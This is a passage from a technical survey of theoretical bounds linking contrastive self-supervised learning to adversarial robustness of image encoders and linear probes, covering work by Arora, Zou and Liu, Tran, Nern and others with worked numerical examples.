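Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, give an example with two-dimensional inputs. The label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, and the augmentation multiplies the second coordinate by random noise. They prove that an encoder can have an arbitrarily small average alignment loss and still perform very differently on data transformed with different multipliers. For instance, an encoder could output the sign of the first coordinate when the second is below a huge cut-off and a constant otherwise. Random views almost never cross the cut-off, so the average loss stays small. But a fixed, enormous multiplier can push nearly every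 input past it, where a classifier on these features can only guess.

Huang and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to relate worst-case alignment to average alignment. If f is smooth and the views change smoothly with the augmentation settings, the views near a badly aligned one are also fairly badly aligned, and together they raise the average loss. This gives a bound on R in terms of the average loss, but the constants are enormous. For example, suppose the only continuous setting is the strength of a colour change, and its full range can move an image by 10. With L = 0.1, a = 0.025 and no more than 120 discrete augmentations, R is at most 6.9 million times the square root of the mean squared distance between views. To guarantee R ≤ 0.1, that mean would have to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The result proves that sufficiently good average alignment guarantees good worst-case alignment, but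 it gives no useful value of R for a real encoder.

ArCL instead changes the training by drawing several views of each image and using the least similar pair as the positive pair. Zhao and colleagues applied it to MoCo, another contrastive method, for 50 extra epochs after 800 epochs of ordinary pretraining on ImageNet. With four views per image, the average linear-probe accuracy on nine smaller datasets was 74.4%, compared with 72.2% after 50 extra epochs of ordinary training. With fine-tuning, the averages were 86.4% and 83.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 70.6% to 69.8%. Drawing the same number of views but averaging over all pairs gave about the same results as the ordinary method, so the gain came from training on the least similar pair.

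These experiments test transfer to different kinds of images, and Zhao and colleagues say they are not studying adversarial robustness. Their theory also suggests why random views are a poor substitute for an attack. In their bound, the gap between the worst of m sampled views and the true worst case shrinks as m^(−1/k), where k is the number of augmentation settings. With ten settings, halving the gap takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many views. In a perturbation ball with 3,072 dimensions, it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many. Attacks such as PGD avoid this problem by following gradients instead of sampling.

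### How strong the augmentations should be

Stronger augmentations bring different images of a class closer together, but they also make the views of a single image harder to align. Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, put both effects into one bound on the loss of a classifier built from class centres. Besides the contrastive loss, it contains two average feature distances:

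- the distance from a random view of one image to the closest view of another image in its class
- the largest distance between two views of the same image.

Small crops from photographs of different cars are more likely to match, but two small crops of the same car may show a wheel and a windscreen, which have little in common. Cui and colleagues trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with different crop sizes and probabilities of colour distortion. Stronger augmentation reduced the distance between images of the same class and increased the distance between views of the same image. The settings with the smallest sum of these distances also gave the best linear-probe accuracy.

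Unlike the theorem of Huang and colleagues, this bound doesn't require a main part whose images all have similar views. But it multiplies everything by 1/(1 − τ), where τ is the probability that at least one negative shares the anchor's class. The experiments used batches of 1,024 images, which in SimCLR means 2,046 negatives per pair. With 100 equally common classes, the factor is then about 850 million. Cui and colleagues took this factor from earlier work for simplicity and note that other versions could replace it. With a factor this large, the bound can't certify an accuracy, though it can still explain the trade-off.

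Another version replaces each feature distance with L times a pixel distance. This is reasonable for two similar crops from different images. For two very different crops of the same image, it leaves out the effect of alignment during training, which can bring their features much closer together than L alone guarantees.

### Views that tie different classes together

The bound 2a + Lδ holds whether or not the two images belong to the same class. If a crop of a dog photograph shows only the water behind the dog, it may closely match a crop of a ship photograph, and the bound then limits the distance between the dog's features and the ship's. Suppose their features are 1 apart, their closest views differ by 0.5 and L = 0.1. The two alignment errors must then add up to at least 0.95, so at least one of the images has views whose features are 0.475 or more apart. A smaller L tightens this constraint.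 A smooth encoder can't align all views and also separate the classes if views of different classes nearly coincide.

Huang and colleagues assume that different classes share no views. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, drop that assumption. They show crops of one dog photograph that look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. They define the labelling error as the probability that a view's true label differs from that of its original image. Their bound on the downstream loss has an extra term for positive pairs with different labels. This term measures how far the mislabelled view's features lie from the centre of the other view's class, and it falls to zero as the labelling error does.

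One remedy is to simplify each image before training, using a singular value decomposition to keep only the main patterns in its pixel values. Chen, Chen and colleagues find that this reduces the labelling error but can also remove the similarities that connect images of the same class. They recommend combining it with weak augmentation, synthetic training images and a moderate number of features, such as 512 or 1,024. The synthetic images help restore the within-class connections that weak augmentation leaves out.

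### Classes whose views do not overlap

Cui and colleagues doubt that different photographs often share an identical view. Huang and colleagues can allow a gap of δ between views because the Lipschitz constant limits how much the encoder's output can change across it. Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, restrict the encoder differently. They assume that if a feature the network can compute splits a cluster of similar images, it also separates some image in that cluster from one of its own views. Contrastive training penalises separating an image from its views, so it also discourages features that split clusters.

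Parulekar and colleagues study a model in which every feature is either −1 or 1. If the network can keep each cluster whole and spread the clusters evenly over all combinations of features, then the encoders that minimise InfoNCE are exactly those that do so. A small network on top of the features can then solve any two-class task that keeps the clusters whole. This guarantee disappears without a limit on the encoder. They construct a dataset on which an encoder minimises InfoNCE, yet every classifier on its features gets at least half of the inputs wrong on one such task.

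When views don't overlap, some limit on the encoder is therefore necessary, but it need not be a limit on L. Parulekar and colleagues restrict how the encoder behaves only on natural images and their views. A feature can still flip at a perturbed image that is neither, so their result doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker.

### How close this comes to training with labels

Contrastive training might pull each class's features together without relying on similar views if it were nearly the same as supervised training. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a loss close to InfoNCE by starting from a supervised objective and replacing the labels with augmentations. Luthra and colleagues bounded the gap between a contrastive loss and a version without same-class negatives. They also show that perfectly minimising that version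 would give all views of all images in a class the same features and place the class centres equally far apart.

Ordinary contrastive training does not necessarily reach this outcome, because the small gap between the two losses holds for any encoder and doesn't imply that they have the same minimiser. Luthra and colleagues say that one can't generally expect a small ratio of spread to separation without labels. Their proof also treats the features of each training view as free variables, so it doesn't apply to a perturbed image that was not among those views.

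Another explanation for the success of linear probes is that telling two classes apart depends mainly on the spread along the line between their centres, not the total spread. In one bound on the probe's error, the effect of the total spread shrinks as the number of labelled images per class grows, while the effect of the spread along this line remains. If a class has a root mean square spread of 0.5, divided equally among 512 directions, its spread along any one of them is 0.5/√512, or about 0.022.

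An attacker can concentrate the perturbation's effect in one direction instead of dividing it among 512. With Lε = 0.17, the Lipschitz bound allows a shift along the line between the centres nearly eight times as large as the spread of clean features along that line. A linear probe can therefore be accurate on clean images even if each class's features are widely scattered, while a small, well-aimed change to the features still moves an image across the boundary.

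## Bounds that link the contrastive loss to downstream robustness

The bounds so far depend on quantities that have to be measured separately, such as L, the alignment error and the distances between class centres. Other work starts from the contrastive loss itself. Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, proved that a low contrastive loss guarantees a low classification loss on clean inputs. Later papers extended the proof to attacked inputs.

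### From contrastive loss to classification loss

Arora and colleagues assume that the data come from latent classes, which exist but are hidden from the training algorithm. To make a positive pair, nature draws a class at random and then two inputs x and x⁺ independently from it. A negative x⁻ comes from another random draw of a class, which may turn out to be the same one. With one negative, the contrastive loss is

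L_un(f) = E ℓ(⟨f(x), f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)⟩),

where ℓ(v) is either the hinge loss max(0, 1 − v) or the logistic loss log₂(1 + e^(−v)). Both are convex, never increase with v and equal 1 at v = 0. The numerical examples below use the hinge loss.

The downstream task is to tell two latent classes apart. Arora and colleagues analyse the mean classifier, which picks the class whose centre μ has the larger inner product with f(x). It agrees with the nearest-centre classifier if the centres have equal length. For an input x from class A, the loss against class B is ℓ(⟨f(x), μ_A − μ_B⟩). Let L_sup be the average of this loss over inputs and pairs of classes. Every misclassified input has a loss of at least 1, so the average error rate is at most L_sup.

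The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. For a fixed anchor x, the contrastive loss averaged over x⁺ from class A and x⁻ from class B is therefore at least ℓ(⟨f(x), μ_A − μ_B⟩). Contrastive training uses one random image as a noisy substitute for each class centre, and using the true centres instead cannot raise the average loss.

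If x⁻ comes from the anchor's own class, the two centres cancel and the lower bound is ℓ(0) = 1. Let τ be the probability of this event (in this section τ is not the temperature). Then L_un ≥ (1 − τ)L_sup + τ, or

L_sup ≤ (L_un − τ)/(1 − τ).

With ten equally common classes, τ is 0.1. A contrastive loss of 0.3 then gives L_sup ≤ 0.22, so the mean classifier is right at least 78% of the time on the average pair of classes.

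The average loss over pairs of classes can be low even when the classifier fails on some pairs. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the average can be 0.05 even if the classifier can't tell the two classes apart at all in two of those pairs. Two-class tasks are also much easier than tasks with many classes. In Arora and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a linear classifier on the contrastive features scored 93.2% on the average pair but only 36.9% on all 100 classes at once.

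### When a negative shares the anchor's class

Arora and colleagues call this event a class collision. It makes training push apart images that the classifier should keep together. Splitting the contrastive loss by whether a collision occurs gives

L_un = τL₌ + (1 − τ)L_≠,

where L₌ is the average loss with a collision and L_≠ the average loss without one. Jensen's inequality shows that L₌ is at least 1, but it can be far higher if the features of a class are widely scattered. Arora and colleagues measure this scatter by the intraclass deviation

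s(f) = E_c [ √‖Σ_c‖ · E‖f(x)‖ ].

Here Σ_c is the covariance matrix of class c's features and ‖Σ_c‖ is its largest eigenvalue, so √‖Σ_c‖ is the standard deviation along the direction in which those features vary most. The average E_c weights each class by how often it is involved in a collision.

For the hinge loss, a short calculation shows why s(f) is the right quantity. Let w = f(x⁺) − f(x⁻) be the difference between two independent feature vectors of the same class. Its covariance is 2Σ_c, so for a fixed anchor the average of |⟨f(x), w⟩| is at most √2·√‖Σ_c‖·‖f(x)‖. The hinge loss is never more than 1 + |v|, and therefore L₌ ≤ 1 + √2·s(f). Substituting this into the earlier bound gives

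L_sup ≤ L_≠ + √2 · τ/(1 − τ) · s(f).

In the earlier example, where a spread of 0.5 is divided equally among 512 directions, s(f) is 0.022 for features of length 1. For ten classes, collisions then add 0.0035 to the bound. If the whole spread lay along one direction, s(f) would be 0.5 and collisions would add 0.079.

More negatives make collisions more likely. If the classes are equally common and far outnumber the k negatives, the factor in front of s(f) grows roughly as k divided by the number of classes. Arora and colleagues found that extra negatives stopped helping after a point, both on CIFAR-100 and on sentences from Wikipedia articles.

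### Attacking the anchor

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, let an attacker replace the anchor x with any x' in its perturbation ball and leave the positive and negative unchanged. This matches the downstream threat, where the attacker changes a test image after the class centres have been computed. They define two versions of the adversarial contrastive risk:

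- In the original risk, the attacker picks the x' that maximises the average loss over all possible positives and negatives.
- In the surrogate risk, the attacker sees the particular x⁺ and x⁻ before picking x'. This risk is at least as high, and it is easier to minimise in training.

Jensen's inequality holds for every fixed x', so it also holds for the worst one. The attacked version of the bound therefore has the same form as the clean one. Let f̂ be the encoder that minimises the surrogate risk on n training triples (x, x⁺, x⁻). Zou and Liu's Theorem 8 states that, with high probability, for every encoder f in the family being trained,

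L̃_sup(f̂) ≤ (L̃_sur(f) − τ)/(1 − τ) + G_n/(1 − τ).

Here L̃_sup is the average downstream loss under attack, L̃_sur is the surrogate risk, and G_n accounts for training on a finite sample. Ignoring G_n, a surrogate risk of 0.4 with ten classes gives L̃_sup ≤ 0.33, so robust accuracy is at least 67% on the average pair. But the bound requires the true worst-case risk, so a low loss measured with PGD does not certify any level of robust accuracy.

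The surrogate also exaggerates the effect of class collisions. Under the original risk, the calculation for s(f) holds for any x', so with features of length 1 an attack can't push the collision loss above 1 + √2·s(f). Under the surrogate, the attacker sees w and can move the features directly against it, which adds at most Lε‖w‖ to the loss. With a total spread of 0.5 and Lε = 0.17, that is at most 0.12 on average, compared with 0.03 from √2·s(f). The surrogate therefore depends on the total spread of a class, even where the downstream loss does not.

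Zou and Liu reduce this excess by using blocks, an idea they take from Arora and colleagues. The loss uses the average features of b inputs from the anchor's class and of b inputs from the negative's class, instead of one positive and one negative. These averages lie closer to the class centres, so the gap in Jensen's inequality is smaller, and Zou and Liu prove that the resulting bound is at least as tight as the one for pairs. Larger blocks also improved robust accuracy in their experiments. Without labels, however, it is difficult to find b inputs known to share a class. Arora and colleagues suggest using sentences from the same paragraph, but a collection of separate photographs has no obvious equivalent.

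### Where Lipschitz continuity enters

The inequality between the two risks needs no Lipschitz constant, because the maximum over x' already covers every input the attack can produce. Lipschitz continuity enters through G_n, which bounds how far the risk on unseen data can exceed the risk on the training data.

Zou and Liu bound G_n using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random signs. They consider fully connected networks of d layers in which the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most a fixed limit. For ReLU networks, let Λ be the product of these limits. Every network in the family then has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most Λ. For an ℓ2 attack, the main term of G_n is proportional to

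4Λ² · X(X + ε) · √(dP/n),

where X is the largest ℓ2 length of any training input and P is the number of weights. Λ appears squared because the contrastive loss multiplies two feature vectors.

The radius ε has little effect on this term. A CIFAR-10 image can have a Euclidean norm of up to 55.4, so ε = 1.74 raises the term by about 3%. The term is large even at ε = 0. With Λ = 1, three layers and a million weights, bringing it below 1 takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ training triples, even if the omitted constant factor is 1.

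In practice, Λ is also likely to be far above 1. A 512 by 512 matrix that rotates its input has Lipschitz constant 1 but Frobenius norm √512, or about 22.6. Three such layers give Λ ≈ 11,600, even though the network can't increase the distance between any two inputs. For contrastive training without an attacker, *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) replaces the product of Frobenius norms with a spectral-type term, which avoids much of this overestimate.

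The argument fails without a limit on the norms. A large enough network can fit any continuous function on a bounded set, and so almost any pattern of random signs, which makes the complexity as large as it can be. The proof also replaces the infinite family of networks with a finite set that comes close to every member, which is impossible when the weights are unbounded. Zou and Liu conclude that it is difficult to extend their analysis beyond Lipschitz networks. This is a limit of the proof, and a network with large weights may still generalise well.

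### The test on a small network

Zou and Liu tested whether penalising the norms helps by training a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. They added λ times the sum of the layers' Frobenius norms to the adversarial contrastive loss. The table gives the mean classifier's accuracy without the penalty and with λ = 0.002. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step.

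| Attack | ε | Clean, λ = 0 | Clean, λ = 0.002 | Attacked, λ = 0 | Attacked, λ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 75.7% | 74.8% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 53.1% | 55.7% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 74.4% | 76.1% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| FGSM | 0.02 | 54.3% | 54.3% | 45.9% | 45.9% |

The gains are small and hard to attribute to robustness. Under PGD at 0.02, attacked accuracy rose by 1.5 points, but clean accuracy rose by 2.6, so the attack reduced accuracy more with the penalty than without it. Even the networks with λ = 0 used standard weight decay, which also keeps weights small. The theorem concerns the gap between training and test risk, but the table gives only test accuracy.

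Results from a three-layer network are also weak evidence about the encoders people reuse. SimCLR's standard encoder has 50 layers, and a product of norms can grow exponentially with depth. The radii are small too, since 0.02 is about five of the 255 brightness steps, compared with the usual eight. On CIFAR-100, the same design scored 73% under PGD at 0.02, which is implausibly high for 100 classes. The test tasks therefore probably had only a few classes, and the accuracies are not comparable with ordinary CIFAR results.

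### Reducing the dependence on the number of negatives

Zou and Liu's bound grows in proportion to k, the number of negatives per anchor. SimCLR uses 16,382, so this factor alone would make the bound useless. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, had already reduced the dependence on k to logarithmic for training without an attacker. Two papers from 2024 did the same for attacked anchors. One of them, *Generalization Bounds with Logarithmic Negative-Sample Dependence for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024), uses the Lipschitz continuity of the loss and covers linear encoders and deep networks.

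*Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues) also assumes that the similarities inside the loss are Lipschitz in the perturbation. The proof then only has to check a finite grid of perturbations, since every other perturbation is close to a grid point and gives nearly the same loss. The resulting bound contains log(nkM), where M is the number of grid points.

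This removes the problem with k but leaves a larger one. The grid has to fill a ball with the same dimension as the input, so log M is proportional to the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training examples, ε = 1.74 and all norm limits set to 1, log M is about 55,000. Going from one negative to 16,382 adds less than 10. The bound also still contains the squared product of the layer norms. Wen and colleagues suggest projecting the inputs to fewer dimensions, which shrank the gap between training and test performance in their experiments.

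They also criticise Zou and Liu's surrogate because it may overestimate the true adversarial loss. Yet the risk they bound has the same form, with the attacker choosing the perturbation after seeing the positive and the negatives. They prove that the gap shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n if the adversarial training loss is zero. But class collisions keep the expected contrastive loss at or above τ, so an encoder could reach zero only by overfitting the training sample.

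### Separating the contrastive loss from the shift in features

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023) bound the downstream loss under attack by the product of two factors. One depends on the ordinary contrastive loss and the other on how much an attack changes the distribution of the features. Their paper, *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, was first titled *Robust Contrastive Learning With Theory Guarantee*.

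Let r(z) be the density of attacked features at z divided by the density of clean features there. An average over attacked features is then an average over clean features weighted by r. Tran and colleagues measure the downstream loss by the square root of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average of √CE under attack ≤ √(clean CE) · (1 + √D),

where D is the average of (r − 1)² over clean features. They then bound the clean cross-entropy by the contrastive loss plus a correction for the negatives.

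This step needs an assumption about labels. Suppose an encoder produces only two feature vectors, one per class, and a small perturbation can turn either into the other. An attacker who swaps the two vectors makes a previously perfect classifier wrong on every input but leaves the overall distribution of features unchanged, so D = 0. Tran and colleagues define D from the features alone, so their inequality fails for this encoder unless r also accounts for the labels.

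Another of their bounds avoids this problem with an adversarial contrastive loss, in which an attacker perturbs the positive. If an attack swaps the classes, the positive is mapped far from its anchor and the loss is high. This bound also adds a divergence between clean and attacked features, multiplied by 1/t + e^(1/t), where t is the temperature. The factor is 9.4 at t = 0.5 but about 22,000 at t = 0.1, where even a small divergence makes the bound useless.

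A divergence can also be large when the features barely move. If an attack shifts every feature vector by 0.001 to a point where no clean feature lies, D is infinite. The elementary bound Lε instead limits the distance the features move, which here is only 0.001, and most classifiers tolerate a shift that small.

Tran and colleagues turned the theory into a training method that minimises the clean and adversarial contrastive losses and adds two further components. A discriminator (a network trained to distinguish clean from attacked features) is used to keep the two feature distributions close, and sharpness-aware minimisation favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. With an 18-layer encoder on CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a linear probe reached 40.91% accuracy under PGD with the two contrastive losses alone. Adding the discriminator raised this to 41.51%, and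 adding sharpness-aware minimisation as well raised it to 41.69%, so the terms particular to their theory contributed 0.78 percentage points in total.

### Sufficient, but not necessary

If G_n is small, a low adversarial contrastive risk is enough for good average robustness downstream. Ordinary contrastive training doesn't minimise that risk, and its loss can be low while the adversarial loss is high. Good clean performance doesn't guarantee robustness either. Ghofrani and Jamshidi's SimCLR probe is accurate on clean images but almost always wrong under attack.

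A Lipschitz constant can bridge the gap. As with the nearest-centre margin, an attack changes ⟨f(x), μ_A − μ_B⟩ by at most Lε‖μ_A − μ_B‖, and the hinge loss changes no faster than its argument. Although none of these papers states it in this form, Arora and colleagues' bound therefore implies

L̃_sup ≤ (L_un − τ)/(1 − τ) + Lε · (average distance between class centres).

Ten equally spaced centres of length 1 are 1.49 apart. With L_un = 0.3, L = 0.1 and ε = 1.74, the bound on robust error is 0.22 + 0.26 = 0.48, so robust accuracy on the average pair is at least 52%. With L = 0.5, the attack term alone is 1.3, so the bound no longer guarantees any robust accuracy.

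A high contrastive risk does not imply vulnerability either. Suppose an encoder has two features, neither of which changes within an input's perturbation ball. The first is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the second is 3 or −3 at random, regardless of class. The mean classifier gives the second feature zero weight and is perfectly robust, with zero loss. But the second feature dominates the contrastive inner products and raises the contrastive risk to 4.75, with or without an attack. An encoder that maps every input to zero has a risk of only 1, so minimizing the contrastive risk would select it over the first encoder even though it is useless. Arora and colleagues use similar examples to show that contrastive training can fail to select the best available encoder.

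The guarantee also concerns the mean classifier or the best possible linear classifier. A linear probe trained on clean features may differ from both and be less robust.

### Positives that come from one image

All these theorems assume that x and x⁺ are drawn independently from the same class. Arora and colleagues used labels to draw positives this way in their controlled experiments. In practice, positives are usually two views of one image. Tran and colleagues also assume same-class draws in their theory but train on augmented views.

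This difference can break the guarantee. An encoder could assign each photograph its own random unit vector in 512 dimensions and give the same vector to all its views and small perturbations. It would be immune to the attack, and its contrastive loss would be about 0.018, because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. But its features would contain no information about classes, so no linear classifier on them could beat chance on new images. With ten classes, Arora and colleagues' formula would put the downstream loss below (0.018 − 0.1)/0.9, which is negative and therefore impossible. Under their assumption the contrastive loss can never fall below τ, so a lower value shows that the assumption doesn't hold.

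The Jensen step explains what goes wrong. Averaging over views of one image gives the centre of that image's views, not the centre of its class. If features have length 1 and these two centres are on average a distance A apart, the hinge-loss bound for equally common classes becomes

L̃_sup ≤ (L̃_sur − τ + A)/(1 − τ).

The augmented-view argument limits A to at most 0.1 if views of different images in a class are similar enough that all their features lie within 2a + Lδ = 0.1 of each other. In the earlier example with a surrogate risk of 0.4, the guaranteed robust accuracy on the average pair then falls from 67% to 56%.

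## From the encoder's sensitivity to the downstream classifier

Arora and colleagues' guarantee may not hold for a linear probe trained in practice. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved two bounds that hold for any linear classifier on any encoder, whatever the pretraining method. The bounds depend on how far an attack can move the features and don't require a Lipschitz constant for the encoder.

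### How much an attack can raise the loss

Let W be the probe's weight matrix, with one row W_j per class, so that class j gets the score s_j(x) = ⟨W_j, f(x)⟩. The adversarial sensitivity score of the encoder on inputs x₁ to x_n is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ max ‖f(xᵢ + δ) − f(xᵢ)‖,

where each maximum runs over all perturbations δ smaller than ε. The feature distance is ℓ2, but any norm can measure δ. Computing S takes no labels and no downstream classifier, only images.

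Theorem 1 bounds the gap between the average loss under attack and the average loss on clean inputs. Suppose the loss has Lipschitz constant C₁ as a function of the scores, and always lies between 0 and C₂. For n independently drawn inputs that played no part in training, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ w · C₁ · S + C₂ √(ln(2/ρ)/(2n)).

Here w is a norm of W that depends on the norm used in C₁ to measure changes in the scores. For cross-entropy, the natural choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which makes w the length of the longest row of W.

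The proof starts with a single input whose features an attack moves by a vector v. The score of class j changes by ⟨W_j, v⟩, which is at most ‖W_j‖‖v‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. So no score changes by more than w‖v‖, and the loss changes by at most C₁w‖v‖. The perturbation that raises the loss most may not move the features furthest, but using the largest feature change can only increase the bound. Averaging over the n inputs gives the first term. The second comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent, bounded quantities can differ from its expected value. With C₂ = 10, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, this term is 0.14.

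For cross-entropy, C₁ = 2. The loss is −s_y + log Σⱼ exp(s_j), where y is the true class, and if no score changes by more than t, neither term changes by more than t. Cross-entropy depends only on the differences s_j − s_y, so 2w can be tightened slightly to the largest distance between two rows of W, which is never more than 2w.

A global Lipschitz constant L for the encoder bounds every feature change by Lε, so S ≤ Lε. Apart from the sampling term, the loss gap is then at most 2wLε. With w = 1, L = 0.1 and ε = 1.74, this bound is about 0.35.

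### When a prediction cannot change

Theorem 2 is about one input at a time. If the classifier assigns x to class y, no perturbation smaller than ε changes that answer as long as

max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ < min (s_y(x) − s_j(x)) / ‖W_y − W_j‖,

where the minimum runs over all other classes j. The proof is the nearest-centre argument with the rows of W in place of the class centres: moving the features by v reduces the lead of class y over class j by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖‖v‖.

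The right-hand side is the distance in feature space from f(x) to the nearest decision boundary. Many probes also add a fixed offset to each class's score. These offsets cancel in the proof, so the theorem also covers these probes, including the nearest-centre classifier. Replacing the left-hand side with Lε gives the condition that Tsuzuku and colleagues derived for a network's last layer. Nern and colleagues' version is easier to satisfy, since the largest feature change near x may be far below Lε.

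The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the features may move parallel to the boundary.

### Tests on encoders trained with labels

Nern and colleagues tested the theorems on two published encoders, one pretrained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. Both were trained adversarially with class labels, not contrastively. The experiments therefore test the step from encoder to classifier but give no information about a contrastive encoder's sensitivity.

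The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests and streets). The attack was 20-step PGD, with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The ImageNet encoder received images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, so both radii happen to allow the same maximum ℓ2 change, 1.74.

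| Pretraining → new task | Sensitivity score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
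| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

On their own pretraining datasets, the two encoders had sensitivity scores of 1.0 and 1.27. The ImageNet encoder stayed fairly insensitive on Intel Image, which also consists of ordinary photographs, and its probe kept most of its accuracy under attack. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, its score rose from 1.27 to 15.7 and robust accuracy fell to 16%. An encoder that is robust on its pretraining images can therefore still be fragile on others.

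Under PGD, the probe correctly classified every image that met the condition of Theorem 2, along with many that did not. For transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, at most a third of the images it classified correctly under attack met the condition.

Theorem 1 is looser still. In the same setting, the attack raised the average cross-entropy by 0.74, while the bound with w = 4.4 is 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6. A classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so the bound can't rule out that the attack makes the probe useless. Across the six settings, the bound was 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

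Theorem 1 also suggests keeping the probe's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights, w fell from 4.4 to 2.1 for CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10, and the increase in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that fewer predictions changed. Halving every weight halves every difference between scores, which can shrink the increase in loss without changing any prediction on clean or attacked inputs. The scale of W cancels in Theorem 2. They compared only losses, so it is unclear whether the penalty improved robust accuracy.

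### How well the sensitivity score predicts robustness

An engineer could compute S without labels on a new task's images before training anything. Nern and colleagues suggest comparing it with its value on the pretraining data: if the two are similarly small, robustness will probably transfer to a linear probe, and if the new value is much higher, it probably won't.

They checked this by degrading CIFAR-100 images and fitting new probes. Zoom blur raised the CIFAR-100 encoder's score from 0.84 to 1.20 at the highest severity tested. Clean accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 67.3% to 63.9%, but robust accuracy fell 11.3 points, from 46.8% to 35.5%.

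Smaller differences in the score predict robustness poorly. The CIFAR-100 encoder is about twice as sensitive on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet its Fashion-MNIST probe kept a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (67%, compared with 60%). The score does not measure how far the features lie from the decision boundaries. Scores from different encoders are not comparable, because S, like L, depends on the scale of the features.

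Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 by 128 pixels instead of 256 by 256 lowered the ImageNet encoder's score by only a fifth, to 12.7, but robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. The smaller images have a quarter as many pixels, which halves the maximum ℓ2 change an attacker can make at the same ℓ∞ radius, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

One further test did include an encoder without adversarial training. Nern and colleagues trained a small network, again using labels, to predict the orientation of simple two-dimensional shapes, then fitted linear probes for orientation, scale and position. At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the encoder's sensitivity score was 23.8 after ordinary training and 2.29 after adversarial training. The attack's effect on the loss, divided by the norm of the probe's weights, was between 1.20 and 3.32 after ordinary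 training and between 0.02 and 0.10 after adversarial training. Low sensitivity thus carried over to scale and position, which pretraining had not used.

The linear classifier matters as well as the encoder. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised encoders, including SimCLR, with a supervised one. For each, they measured how much an attack changed the direction of the score vector, relative to how much it changed the direction of the features. On CIFAR-10, under a single-step attack, this ratio was 1.5 for SimCLR, whose probe lost 58% of its accuracy, and 3.1 for SwAV, a clustering method, whose probe lost 79%. A stronger attack might give different results. Distances within and between classes, by contrast, did not explain which probes were more robust. This fits Theorem 2, in which clean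 distances matter only in relation to how far an attack can move the features.

### Why a measured score is not a certificate

Both theorems use the true maximum over the perturbation ball, which PGD may miss, so the measured score can only underestimate the true one. Suppose the distance to the boundary is 0.20, PGD moves the features by 0.15 and the true maximum is 0.25. The image appears to meet the condition, yet an attack on it might succeed. Meeting the condition with the measured score is therefore evidence of robustness but does not certify it.

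PGD didn't change the classifier's answer on any image that met the condition. To change the answer, PGD must move the features at least as far as the boundary, so it could have succeeded on one of these images only if the separate search for the largest feature change had found a smaller change than PGD did. The 100% figure shows that this didn't happen, but a stronger attack might succeed where both searches failed.

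Nern and colleagues also argue that most images meeting the condition would survive an attack of twice the radius. In that experiment, 11.3% of CIFAR-10 images met the condition at 8/255 and 18.4% survived at 16/255, but these percentages alone don't show how many of the images that met the condition also survived.

A feature change found by attack sets a lower bound on L, but a certificate requires an upper bound. The ImageNet encoder's average score of 15.7 on CIFAR-10, from perturbations of ℓ2 length at most 1.74, means that its global constant is at least 9. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes networks designed to have a known L, so that a single forward pass gives a guaranteed radius. In *Feature-Space Smoothing*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) obtain a guarantee for existing encoders by averaging the features over random noise.

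### Fine-tuning changes the encoder

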